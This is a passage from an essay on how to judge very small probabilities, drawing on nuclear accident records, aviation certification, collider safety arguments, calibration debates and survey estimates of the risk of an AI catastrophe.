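| Adding partial melts at Saint-Laurent (two) and Greifswald, with Fukushima counted once | 6 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 7,000 |
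| The same, counting Fukushima's reactors separately | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 700,000 |

The rows that count Fukushima once are better tests of Rasmussen's figure, because the last column is calculated as if accidents were independent, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Raju prefers the count of eight because each Fukushima reactor contributed its own years of operation to the total, and that count is right for estimating how often a reactor is damaged.

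Other counts give different rates. Rose and Sweeting estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. In *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counts only Chernobyl and Fukushima as major accidents in more than 20,000 reactor-years. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) warn that so few accidents can't support broad conclusions, so they also examined 99 smaller and larger nuclear incidents. They found that older risk calculations had underestimated the frequency of losses above a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. According to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), almost all studies have found that the industry's method underestimates accident risk.

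Rasmussen's figure is easier to defend than these comparisons suggest, because it covered only American water-cooled reactors of the 1970s. The reactors at Chernobyl and Saint-Laurent used graphite, and only Three Mile Island was American. American reactors had run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years by 2012. At Rasmussen's rate, they would be expected to have had about 0.2 core melts in that time, with an 18% chance of at least one. The record is therefore weak evidence against his figure for the reactors he studied, but much stronger evidence against applying it to reactors worldwide.

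Benjamin and colleagues attribute the worldwide gap to kinds of risk that analysts had not recognised. At Three Mile Island, poor instruments left the operators unable to tell what was happening, and at Chernobyl the operators took actions that no risk analysis of the time covered. Only Fukushima resulted from a kind of risk that analysts had already recognised. Counting that accident alone gives a rate of 1 in 15,000, close to Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000. One accident can't establish a rate, but the comparison suggests that the estimates were too low mainly because analysts had left out some kinds of risk.

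### The reply that newer reactors are safer

Manufacturers and officials claim far lower risks for newer designs. Westinghouse puts the chance of core damage in its AP1000 at about 1 in 2 million per year, and Indian officials gave 1 in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. Raju calculates that the worldwide record rules out rates this low with near certainty, even if safety has improved exponentially.

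A manufacturer can fairly answer that the accidents happened in older reactors. Raju's simplest calculation gives every reactor the same accident rate, though nobody had claimed that Chernobyl was as safe as an AP1000. Some evidence also suggests that safety has improved. Sornette and colleagues found that nuclear incidents became about 70% less frequent after Chernobyl, but the share that turned into very costly accidents did not fall. Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign of learning in the record of core melts.

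But the record is also too short to confirm the manufacturers' figures. By the rule of three, supporting a probability of 1 in 2 million per reactor-year would require about 6 million reactor-years without core damage. Four hundred AP1000 reactors would need about 15,000 years to accumulate that much operating time.

The figures also depend heavily on how analysts calculate them. In *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared older Japanese and American reactors of broadly similar design. The average calculated frequency of core damage was about 1 in 400,000 per year in Japan and 1 in 42,000 per year in the United States. Some of the older Japanese reactors had figures as low as those for new American designs. Narukawa and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the data and assumptions, such as lower failure rates for Japanese pumps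 and generators, and warn against reading a low figure as a direct measure of safety. The figures also exclude earthquakes and tsunamis, which analysts assess separately. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NUREG-1150* had already advised caution about any core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per year.

### Airliners and the billion-hour target

American and European regulators require the probability of each possible catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be less than one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this target from experience. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among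 them.

Nobody can check that target by testing a new aircraft type, because the test would take three billion flight hours without a failure. The philosopher Huw Price estimates in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that there are about 100,000 commercial flights a day. If each lasts two hours, all the world's airlines together would need about 41 years to fly that many hours. Manufacturers therefore have to calculate the probability of failure, much as reactor engineers do.

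Aircraft engineers start from better evidence, however. Feynman describes how makers of aircraft engines first test materials, then individual parts and finally the whole engine, correcting faults at each stage. Many parts closely resemble ones that have already flown for millions of hours. Regulators also forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is. Aircraft therefore carry duplicate systems, and engineers try to keep one event from disabling them all.

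Aircraft manufacturers have sometimes underestimated the risk of catastrophic failure. In 1989 a disc in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. The crew had no procedure for this because the manufacturer had considered losing all three too unlikely to need one, and 112 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after software on each responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly correct the problem.

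In both cases investigators found the cause and regulators required changes to the other aircraft of that type. The DC-10 received a device to keep it from losing all its hydraulic fluid, and the 737 MAX software now compares two sensors. Such changes are a large part of why flying is so safe. Price roughly estimates one serious accident in 10 million flights, assuming three a year. With about 36 million flights a year, three accidents in a single year would be enough to place the true rate between about 1 in 4 million and 1 in 60 million. This overall rate is better supported than the billion-hour figure for any particular system.

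NASA borrowed one of aviation's rules for the Shuttle's main engines and then weakened it. Feynman explains that the Federal Aviation Administration certified an engine for a given time only if two samples had each run for twice as long without failing, and that a cracked turbine blade counted as a failure. After cracks appeared in the Shuttle's blades at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds. An airline regulator would have revised the failure estimate because of the cracks. NASA officials later argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

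### What a first-of-its-kind machine lacks

A new kind of machine has no operating record, so its designers have to take failure rates from tests or from other machines. They can build in backups, but may not know what could disable all of them at once. They also have no accident reports to use in correcting their estimates.

In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) examined the first two flights of new or substantially modified American rockets from experienced developers and found that 15 of 151 launches failed. Risk models usually predict much lower failure rates because they describe a mature rocket, after engineers have found and fixed its early faults. For a hypothetical new design, Cross and Vesely estimated the chance of failure at about 1 in 7 on the first flight and 1 in 75 after ten successes.

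The gap is smaller when a machine uses proven parts. Benjamin and colleagues estimated the ratio of initial risk to the risk from causes that engineers already understood. It was about 10 for the Soviet Soyuz family, 5 for the Shuttle (as of the Challenger flight) and 3 for the American Atlas. It was about 1 for the Delta rocket because its builders had started from Thor, an earlier rocket that failed in 5 of its first 10 launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

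Engineers can also look for errors before any accident. A separate team tested the Shuttle's flight software for faults, as a suspicious customer would. The team found only about six unexpected errors, and NASA treated each as serious. Feynman rated this work highly and the booster programme poorly.

Benjamin and colleagues note that tests of individual subsystems tend not to reveal how the subsystems affect one another, as when foam from the fuel tank made the hole in Columbia's wing. Tests of the complete vehicle might reveal such interactions, but they usually cost too much to repeat often enough. Supporting even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 would have taken about 300 Shuttle flights without a loss, more than twice as many as NASA ever flew.

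## The chance that the argument behind a tiny probability is wrong

Reactor analysts underestimated the risk of accidents mainly because they left some kinds of accident out of their calculations. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses a standard rule of probability to add a term for such omissions afterwards.

Suppose physicists put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is really the chance if their argument is sound, because no argument can fully allow for its own failure. Someone deciding whether to worry needs the overall chance. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

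P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|¬*A*)P(¬*A*)

Here P(*X*|*A*) is the physicists' figure, P(¬*A*) is the chance that the argument fails, and P(*X*|¬*A*) is the chance of the catastrophe if it does. In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument looks very solid, so the reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at only one in a thousand. The reader thinks the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, with a chance of one in a thousand. The second term of the formula is then one in a million, which brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the physicists' figure.

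Almost all of the total probability comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so refining the original calculation would hardly change the total. If the physicists cut their figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would fall by about 0.1%.

A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the physicists calculated. But even if the risk were zero whenever the argument was flawed, the total would fall only from 1 in a billion to 0.999 in a billion. Allowing for a flaw can therefore raise the estimate far more than it can lower it. For a published risk of 10%, by contrast, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw leaves the total between 9.99% and 10.09%.

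The method also applies to Ord and colleagues' own paper. They consider a reader who thinks there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and that published figures should be taken at face value. That reader's estimate would still be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the physicists' figure.

### Errors of theory, model and calculation

To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, a model of which bodies matter and where they are, and a calculation. The argument is sound only if the theory and model are good enough for the purpose and the calculation is correct. Ord and colleagues therefore split P(*A*) into three factors:

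P(*A*) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age. Kelvin calculated it from the flow of heat, before anyone knew that radioactivity warms the planet from within. Many geophysicists now think his bigger mistake was to assume that heat moves through the Earth's interior only by conduction, an assumption the engineer John Perry challenged in 1895. If they are right, the main error was in Kelvin's model rather than his theory, so it can be hard to classify such failures.

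The Castle Bravo nuclear test of March 1954 is a clearer case of a bad model. American designers understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of the isotope lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues cite the Mars Climate Orbiter as an example of a calculation error. NASA lost it in 1999 because a contractor's software used imperial units and NASA's used metric ones.

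Rutherford's "moonshine" remark is harder to fit into the scheme, because he was right about protons and the mistake was extending the remark to other methods.

Ord and colleagues also looked for evidence of how often scientific arguments fail. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. For errors in simple arithmetic, they used hospital records, in which about 1–2% of drug administrations involved a wrong dose. They concluded that one mistake per thousand simple calculations "does not seem unreasonable" for people who assess risks.

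These figures are weak evidence about physics. A nurse on a busy ward has little time to check a dose, while a physicist may spend months on a calculation that colleagues then repeat. Retractions include fraud and leave out serious errors that nobody noticed. Many errors also don't change the conclusion. One study that Ord and colleagues cite found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results sampled from two leading journals, but these were mostly rounding and copying errors. The evidence is strong enough to show that a long argument shouldn't be treated as certain, but not to determine whether a particular physics paper has a 1% or a 0.01% chance of a fatal flaw.

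### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Ord and colleagues applied their method to particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which opened in New York State in 2000, or the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which opened near Geneva in 2008, might destroy the planet. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000) considered three ways this could happen. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself. Or it might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, starting a bubble that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

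The main reply is that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, already hit the Earth with more energy than any collider can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues estimated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that these natural collisions have repeated the LHC's whole research programme about 100,000 times on Earth and a billion times on the Sun. By the rule of three, the Earth's survival would put the chance of disaster per programme below about 3 in 100,000, and the Sun's survival would put it below about 3 in a billion.

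Those limits hold only if natural collisions are as dangerous as those in a collider. This was hard to show in the early safety papers for RHIC. Jaffe and colleagues pointed to the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it and has survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays. But RHIC collides gold nuclei, and the natural collisions they counted mostly involved iron. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, stressed that the Moon's survival gives no useful limit if only collisions between very heavy nuclei can make dangerous strangelets.

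A second group, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, argued that strangelets formed in space would end up inside new stars and make them explode, which astronomers would have noticed. Kent found a gap in this argument too, because a strangelet that lasted between a microsecond and a million years would usually decay before it reached a star but could still be dangerous on Earth.

Some of the physicists also misread their own numbers. Dar and colleagues calculated that the risk was below 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years, and concluded that the machine could safely run for 500 million years. Kent (2003) explained in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that this limit is consistent with a high chance of destroying the Earth during so long a run. Jaffe and colleagues first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but removed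 such remarks after Kent objected.

In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom identified a selection effect in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*. All observers will find that their own planet has survived so far, however common planetary disasters are, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety. They proposed a new limit on the frequency of disasters based on how late the Earth formed, because if disasters were frequent, most civilisations would have arisen on older planets. Ord and colleagues treat this limit as a repair but warn that it might contain its own errors.

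In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent points out that a disaster can destroy a planet only after the planet exists. If disasters strike at a constant rate, a young planet and an old one have the same chance of surviving their first four billion years, so the Earth's late formation is not evidence about the rate. This objection seems right, and it means both the original argument and its published correction were flawed.

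None of these flaws was evidence that RHIC was dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues also had theoretical reasons to think that negatively charged strangelets, the dangerous kind, do not exist and that a collider could not make them. The episode supports Ord and colleagues' claim that safety arguments often fail, but it also suggests that P(*X*|¬*A*) can stay very small even when an argument fails.

Ord and colleagues note that Dar's paper needed about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the calculated risk of 2 in a billion per year. They say this would "easily overshadow" the estimate, and Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, makes the same comparison. But a catastrophe doesn't follow from a flaw in the argument, so the 0.3% has to be multiplied by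 P(*X*|¬*A*), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The result exceeds 2 in a billion only if P(*X*|¬*A*) is above about 1 in 1.5 million, which may well be true but needs an argument.

### What independent arguments add

The case against dangerous black holes at the LHC changed several times. According to Johnson, physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances. A 2003 safety report for CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, concluded that such black holes would evaporate at once by Hawking radiation. Nearly all physicists accept this process, but nobody has observed it, and in 2004 one of the theory's pioneers questioned it.

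Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked what would happen if Hawking radiation did not exist. They found a gap in the simple cosmic-ray argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move at nearly the speed of light and, if it had no electric charge, could pass through the Earth. Two LHC beams meet head-on, so some of the black holes they made might be slow enough to remain inside the Earth.

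Their first answer is that most of these black holes would start out charged, because they form from charged particles. The Earth would stop charged black holes even at cosmic-ray speeds, so its survival shows they are harmless. This argument would not apply to black holes that lost their charge without evaporating, but the two processes depend on much the same quantum physics.

In case that answer fails, Giddings and Mangano also considered white dwarfs, burnt-out stars with roughly the Sun's mass in the Earth's volume. In the theories they studied, gravity returns to its familiar strength beyond a certain distance. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth was in danger. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that stopped inside white dwarfs and destroyed them, but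 astronomers see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so every distance is covered. The white-dwarf argument also avoids Tegmark and Bostrom's selection effect, because people on Earth would still be alive to notice distant stars disappearing.

A second argument helps less the more likely it is to fail when the first one does, as with a reactor's backup pumps. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and one in ten of the flaws in the first also invalidates the second, both will be wrong in about 1 in 1,000 cases. If they were independent, both would be wrong in 1 in 10,000.

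The black-hole arguments rely on fairly independent physics, one on quantum theory and the other mainly on gravity, the behaviour of dense matter and the observed ages of stars. But Kent warned in the case of RHIC that limits based on observation still depend on theory, so a surprise in the theory could weaken both. Giddings and Mangano tried to allow for this by assuming the worst wherever they were unsure, much as LA-602 did for atmospheric ignition. Pessimistic assumptions protect against wrong inputs, but not against an algebra mistake or a process that nobody has thought of.

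The safety reviews were less independent checks on one another. Ellis and colleagues took the white-dwarf calculation from Giddings and Mangano's paper, and Mangano co-wrote both. Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN. Johnson quotes one of them, John Ellis, as later calling the reviews "a foregone conclusion", though Ellis added that the public was entitled to see the arguments. Ord and colleagues recommend assigning a separate team to look for a danger. Kent took on that job for RHIC without being asked.

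Repeated review can also miss errors. A comment on *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, an online discussion of the collider, cites research in which checking typically found about 80% of errors. Four independent checks of that quality would miss a given error only about once in 600 cases. Yet four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 missed what Johnson calls a design defect in the LHC's magnets, and one of the magnets exploded during a test in 2007. We know about this flaw because the reviews missed it, so we can't use it to estimate how often reviews fail, but it suggests that successive reviewers can overlook an error for the same reason.

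Ord and colleagues did not think the 2008 reports settled whether to run the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths in exchange for the research, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million, given the 6.5 billion people alive at the time. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flawed argument, P(*X*|¬*A*), would have to be below about 0.15%. Ord and colleagues saw no good argument for a figure that low.

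Giddings and Mangano's paper can be used to estimate the chance of disaster if its white-dwarf calculation is wrong. A disaster would still require extra dimensions of the right kind, black holes that don't evaporate, and some way for them to lose their charge. If these had probabilities of 10%, 1% and 10%, each assuming the ones before it, the combined chance would be 0.01%, well below Ord and colleagues' limit. Those numbers are invented, and most physicists would choose much lower ones. But a flaw in the basic quantum theory would raise the last two probabilities together, so the combined chance depends on which part of the argument is wrong.

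### Why the formula sets no minimum probability

The formula allows probabilities below the rate of human error, say one in a thousand, though people sometimes conclude from examples like these that it rules them out. In the table, the estimate stays at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw stays at one in a thousand, while only the probability of the event if the argument is flawed changes.

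| Chance of the event if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

A lottery ticket belongs near the bottom of the table. Suppose a player calculates that a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the player has misread the rules and the true figure is 1 in 10 million. The overall chance of winning is then less than 1% higher than the player calculated. If the player instead refused to assign any probability below one in a million, a one-dollar ticket for a 50-million-dollar prize would seem to be worth 50 dollars.

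A universal minimum probability also leads to a contradiction. A reader of *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* observed that there may be more than a thousand theories about how the Earth will be destroyed, of which at most one can be true. If each had a probability of at least one in a thousand, 1,001 of them would add up to more than 100%. Another reader suggested starting from the human error rate and going lower once there is evidence such as the cosmic-ray record. This is reasonable if the evidence bears on the claim.

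Another form of the same objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. In *Unknown unknowns*, Crease (2016) complains that people who cite unspecified dangers as a reason to close colliders do science a disservice. That complaint is fair against someone who can't describe any danger, but it is weaker against Kent, who named particular assumptions and explained how each could fail.

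### The dispute over one-in-a-million confidence

In 2015 the writer Scott Alexander criticized people who put the chance of human-level AI this century at one in a million or less. He argued that anyone who is well calibrated at that level should be able to make a million similar predictions about technology and get only one wrong. At 25 predictions a page, he calculated, they would fill about 27 books as long as *War and Peace*. Few people would expect to fill even the first book without a mistake. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of an olympiad gold medal were far less confident than this, even though they were looking only three years ahead.

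Alexander's second argument is stronger because it does not depend on imagining a million predictions. Someone who gives human-level AI a one-in-a-million chance must give every route to it a chance no higher than that. Suppose there is a 1% chance that scientists learn to engineer people much cleverer than any alive today, and a 1% chance that those people then build such an AI. That route has a 1 in 10,000 chance, a hundred times the original estimate. Most people who say "one in a million" probably haven't considered this route or others like it.

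The pseudonymous writer komponisto (2010) had already defended extreme confidence in *Advancing Certainty*, arguing that a probability measures the strength of the evidence, not how bold a person feels. Making a million predictions seems daunting partly because people get tired, so komponisto suggested imagining a computer that applies the same model of the world to every case. If we think the model is wrong, we need a reason, and "science has been wrong before" is a poor one. We know why Kelvin was wrong about the age of the Earth, and we can avoid repeating his mistake.

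This is a good objection to lowering one's confidence by habit. But after fixing Kelvin's error, we still don't know how many others remain. A record of failures is also evidence about the methods that produced them, so a forecaster who uses the same kind of reasoning that has often failed in the same field has a specific reason for doubt. The record counts for much less when the method has changed or someone has tested it separately.

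The two sides also had different cases in mind. *I've got to admit I disagree with a lot of Advancing Certainty*, a later exchange between them, turned to a murder case in which komponisto had put the chance of guilt at 0.1%. Alexander doubted that anyone could judge a thousand such trials and be wrong only once, and mentioned having recently missed two out of ten quiz questions at 96% confidence. That is weak evidence of overconfidence, since a well-calibrated person would do as badly about 6% of the time. Another participant suggested that a judge could reach that accuracy by sorting the trials into obvious and contested ones and claiming near-certainty only about the obvious ones. Similarly, a person with a calculator could probably go through the first thousand odd numbers and say which are prime, with at most one mistake.

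Alexander accepts that we can be extremely sure a given lottery ticket will lose. With 100 million tickets and one winner, a person could predict that each of a million tickets will lose and have a 99% chance of making no mistakes. The rules of the lottery justify this confidence, and the other tickets are real alternatives that share the remaining probability. There is no similar set of 100 million equally likely futures of which only one contains human-level AI.

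A tiny probability is not always reassuring, even when there are many alternatives. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* discusses satellites that may collide. Suppose two satellites will collide if they pass within 10 metres of each other, and the best estimate is that they are heading for the same point. If tracking data place the second satellite somewhere in a circle 100 metres in radius around the first, with every point equally likely, the chance of a collision is 1 in 100. If worse data widen the circle to a radius of 10 kilometres, the chance falls to one in a million. It falls because the operator knows less about where the satellites are, not because they are safer. Better data could raise the chance 10,000 times, whereas a lottery player has no such data to wait for before the draw.

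The table applies both sides' arguments to several kinds of claim.

| Event given a tiny chance | Basis for the number | If the basis fails |
|---|---|---|
| A given lottery ticket wins | Known rules and many equivalent tickets | The chance almost certainly stays tiny |
| The LHC makes a dangerous black hole | Several partly independent arguments | Several unlikely things must still be true |
| A new reactor's core melts this year | A calculation that may omit a shared cause | The chance could approach the 1 in several thousand seen in older reactors |
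| Human-level AI arrives this century | Judgment about future research | The chance could be large |

The reply about lotteries therefore applies to the first row and partly to the second, and Alexander's challenge applies to the last. For a reactor, the accident record is the more useful warning.

Claims about an AI catastrophe can fall at either end of the table, depending on how much they cover. A story in which a particular company's system causes a disaster by a particular method in a particular month is one of a vast number of possible stories, and its chance may well be below one in a million. As the philosopher David Thorstad argues, people who propose such a risk also have to give reasons for taking it seriously. But the claim that AI will cause some catastrophe this century covers all of those stories, including ones nobody has thought of, so showing that one of them is extremely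 unlikely does little to lower the total probability.

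## How to state a small probability of AI catastrophe

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the chance that AI will end in disaster, ranging from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Part of that spread reflects real disagreement, but these and other published estimates also cover different events and time periods.

### What the published figures measure

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Both groups gave higher figures for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, with 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among experts.

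The date affected the estimates much more than the size of the disaster did. Superforecasters put AI-caused extinction at 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The period to 2100 was about ten times as long as the period to 2030, but the estimate was 3,800 times as high. Two writers who quoted estimates for different dates would seem to disagree sharply, even though they were reporting the same forecasters' views.

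Even someone who knows these figures well can mix up which event they refer to. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger recalled that experts had put the probability of extinction from AI at 6%, and superforecasters had put it at 1%, but those were the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause.

Surveys of AI researchers have asked about a broader event than extinction. A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers asked some of them for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Disempowerment could mean that people survive but permanently lose control of their future, so a researcher could answer 5% and still think extinction very unlikely.

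It is hard to know how well these researchers represent their field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the organisers invited about 20,000 people, so only about 14% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because he thought many were written from the perspective of people who fear an AI apocalypse. If many others declined for that reason, the results are too high for the field as a whole. Self-selection can have a large effect. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was about 50%.

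*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Someone could hold this policy view whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question covered every cause, not just AI, and most of them presumably already thought such risks were serious. They also differed in what they took "disempowerment" to mean. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

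The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest expert figures, from a survey of its AI panel in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of people within some five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. For a far smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median estimate was 62%.

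| Date | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | 29 AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 | 30 AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people in five years | 2100 | 12% |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | None | 5% |
| February 2026 | 59 safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |
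| May–June 2026 | AI experts on a panel | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people in five years | 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |

Only the third and last rows describe nearly the same event. The 2026 experts gave slightly lower figures than the 2022 experts, even when they assumed rapid progress, though the two groups contained different people.

Individuals' estimates are harder to compare. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes this, then restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, which more than doubles the implied annual risk. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of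 extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high".

The estimate below 0.01% came from the AI researcher Yann LeCun and is at least 500 times lower than the median in the 2023 survey. *The AI Risk Spectrum* took its list from secondary sources such as Wikipedia and gives no date or definition for his number, so readers can't tell whether he was estimating the risk of extinction this century or something narrower.

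### Whether to give a number at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on any of these figures, because forecasters have no good way to justify them to a sceptic.

Narayanan and Kapoor find no suitable reference class from which a forecaster could take a base rate for AI catastrophe. People have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't infer from these whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it. Nobody has a theory of how technology and government will develop that would let a forecaster calculate the risk, as astronomers do for asteroids. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, and use data from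 nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests.

Without a base rate or a theory, the forecaster can only point to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this fails too, because a record can't show whether a forecaster tends to overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event they are asked about. One always states it, and the other does the same except that they never go below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, showing which forecaster is better would take on the order of a hundred million events with the log score and a trillion with the Brier score.

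Those numbers are so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters judge different events, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they judged the same events, their scores would differ only on the 1% of events whose true chance is below 1%. A rough calculation suggests that the better forecaster would then have a 95% chance of winning on the log score after about 140,000 events, including about 1,400 rare ones. Extreme overestimates are easier to detect, because by the rule of three, about 300 cases without an occurrence cast doubt on a forecast of 1%. That makes it possible in principle to catch forecasters overestimating rare events, but nobody has hundreds of settled cases that resemble human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a good record on elections or benchmarks is weak support for a figure like 0.38%.

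Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe may be too high. People who believe AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The log score also gives unsure forecasters a reason to choose the top of their range, because it penalizes overconfidence much more than caution.

Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They argue that people who want to restrict AI based on a high estimate must defend it. This may be a fair rule for deciding whether to pass a law, but it is a poor way to estimate a probability. Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress far more often than they have overestimated it, which could make their risk estimates too low.

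Karger has argued for publishing numbers, though not as a direct reply. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts, because they assume the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely say how large they think it is. A published figure lets others say whether they are more or less worried and why. Karger compares this with the surveys that have tracked economists' inflation expectations since the 1960s. The comparison is imperfect because economists can soon check their forecasts against actual inflation.

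In the spring of 2023, a project brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. After perhaps 50 to 100 hours of work each, they had hardly converged. But they agreed almost exactly on the chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, which the worried group put at 88% and the sceptics at 90%. For a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, which would have been hard to see if people had called themselves only "worried" or "sceptical" without giving numbers.

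Stating probabilities as numbers did not end the dispute, though. Participants looked for questions that events would answer by 2030, but even the best one was expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from the 2022 tournament, where four months of discussion moved neither experts nor superforecasters much. It also reports that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, a mistake that would have been very hard to spot if participants had used only words.

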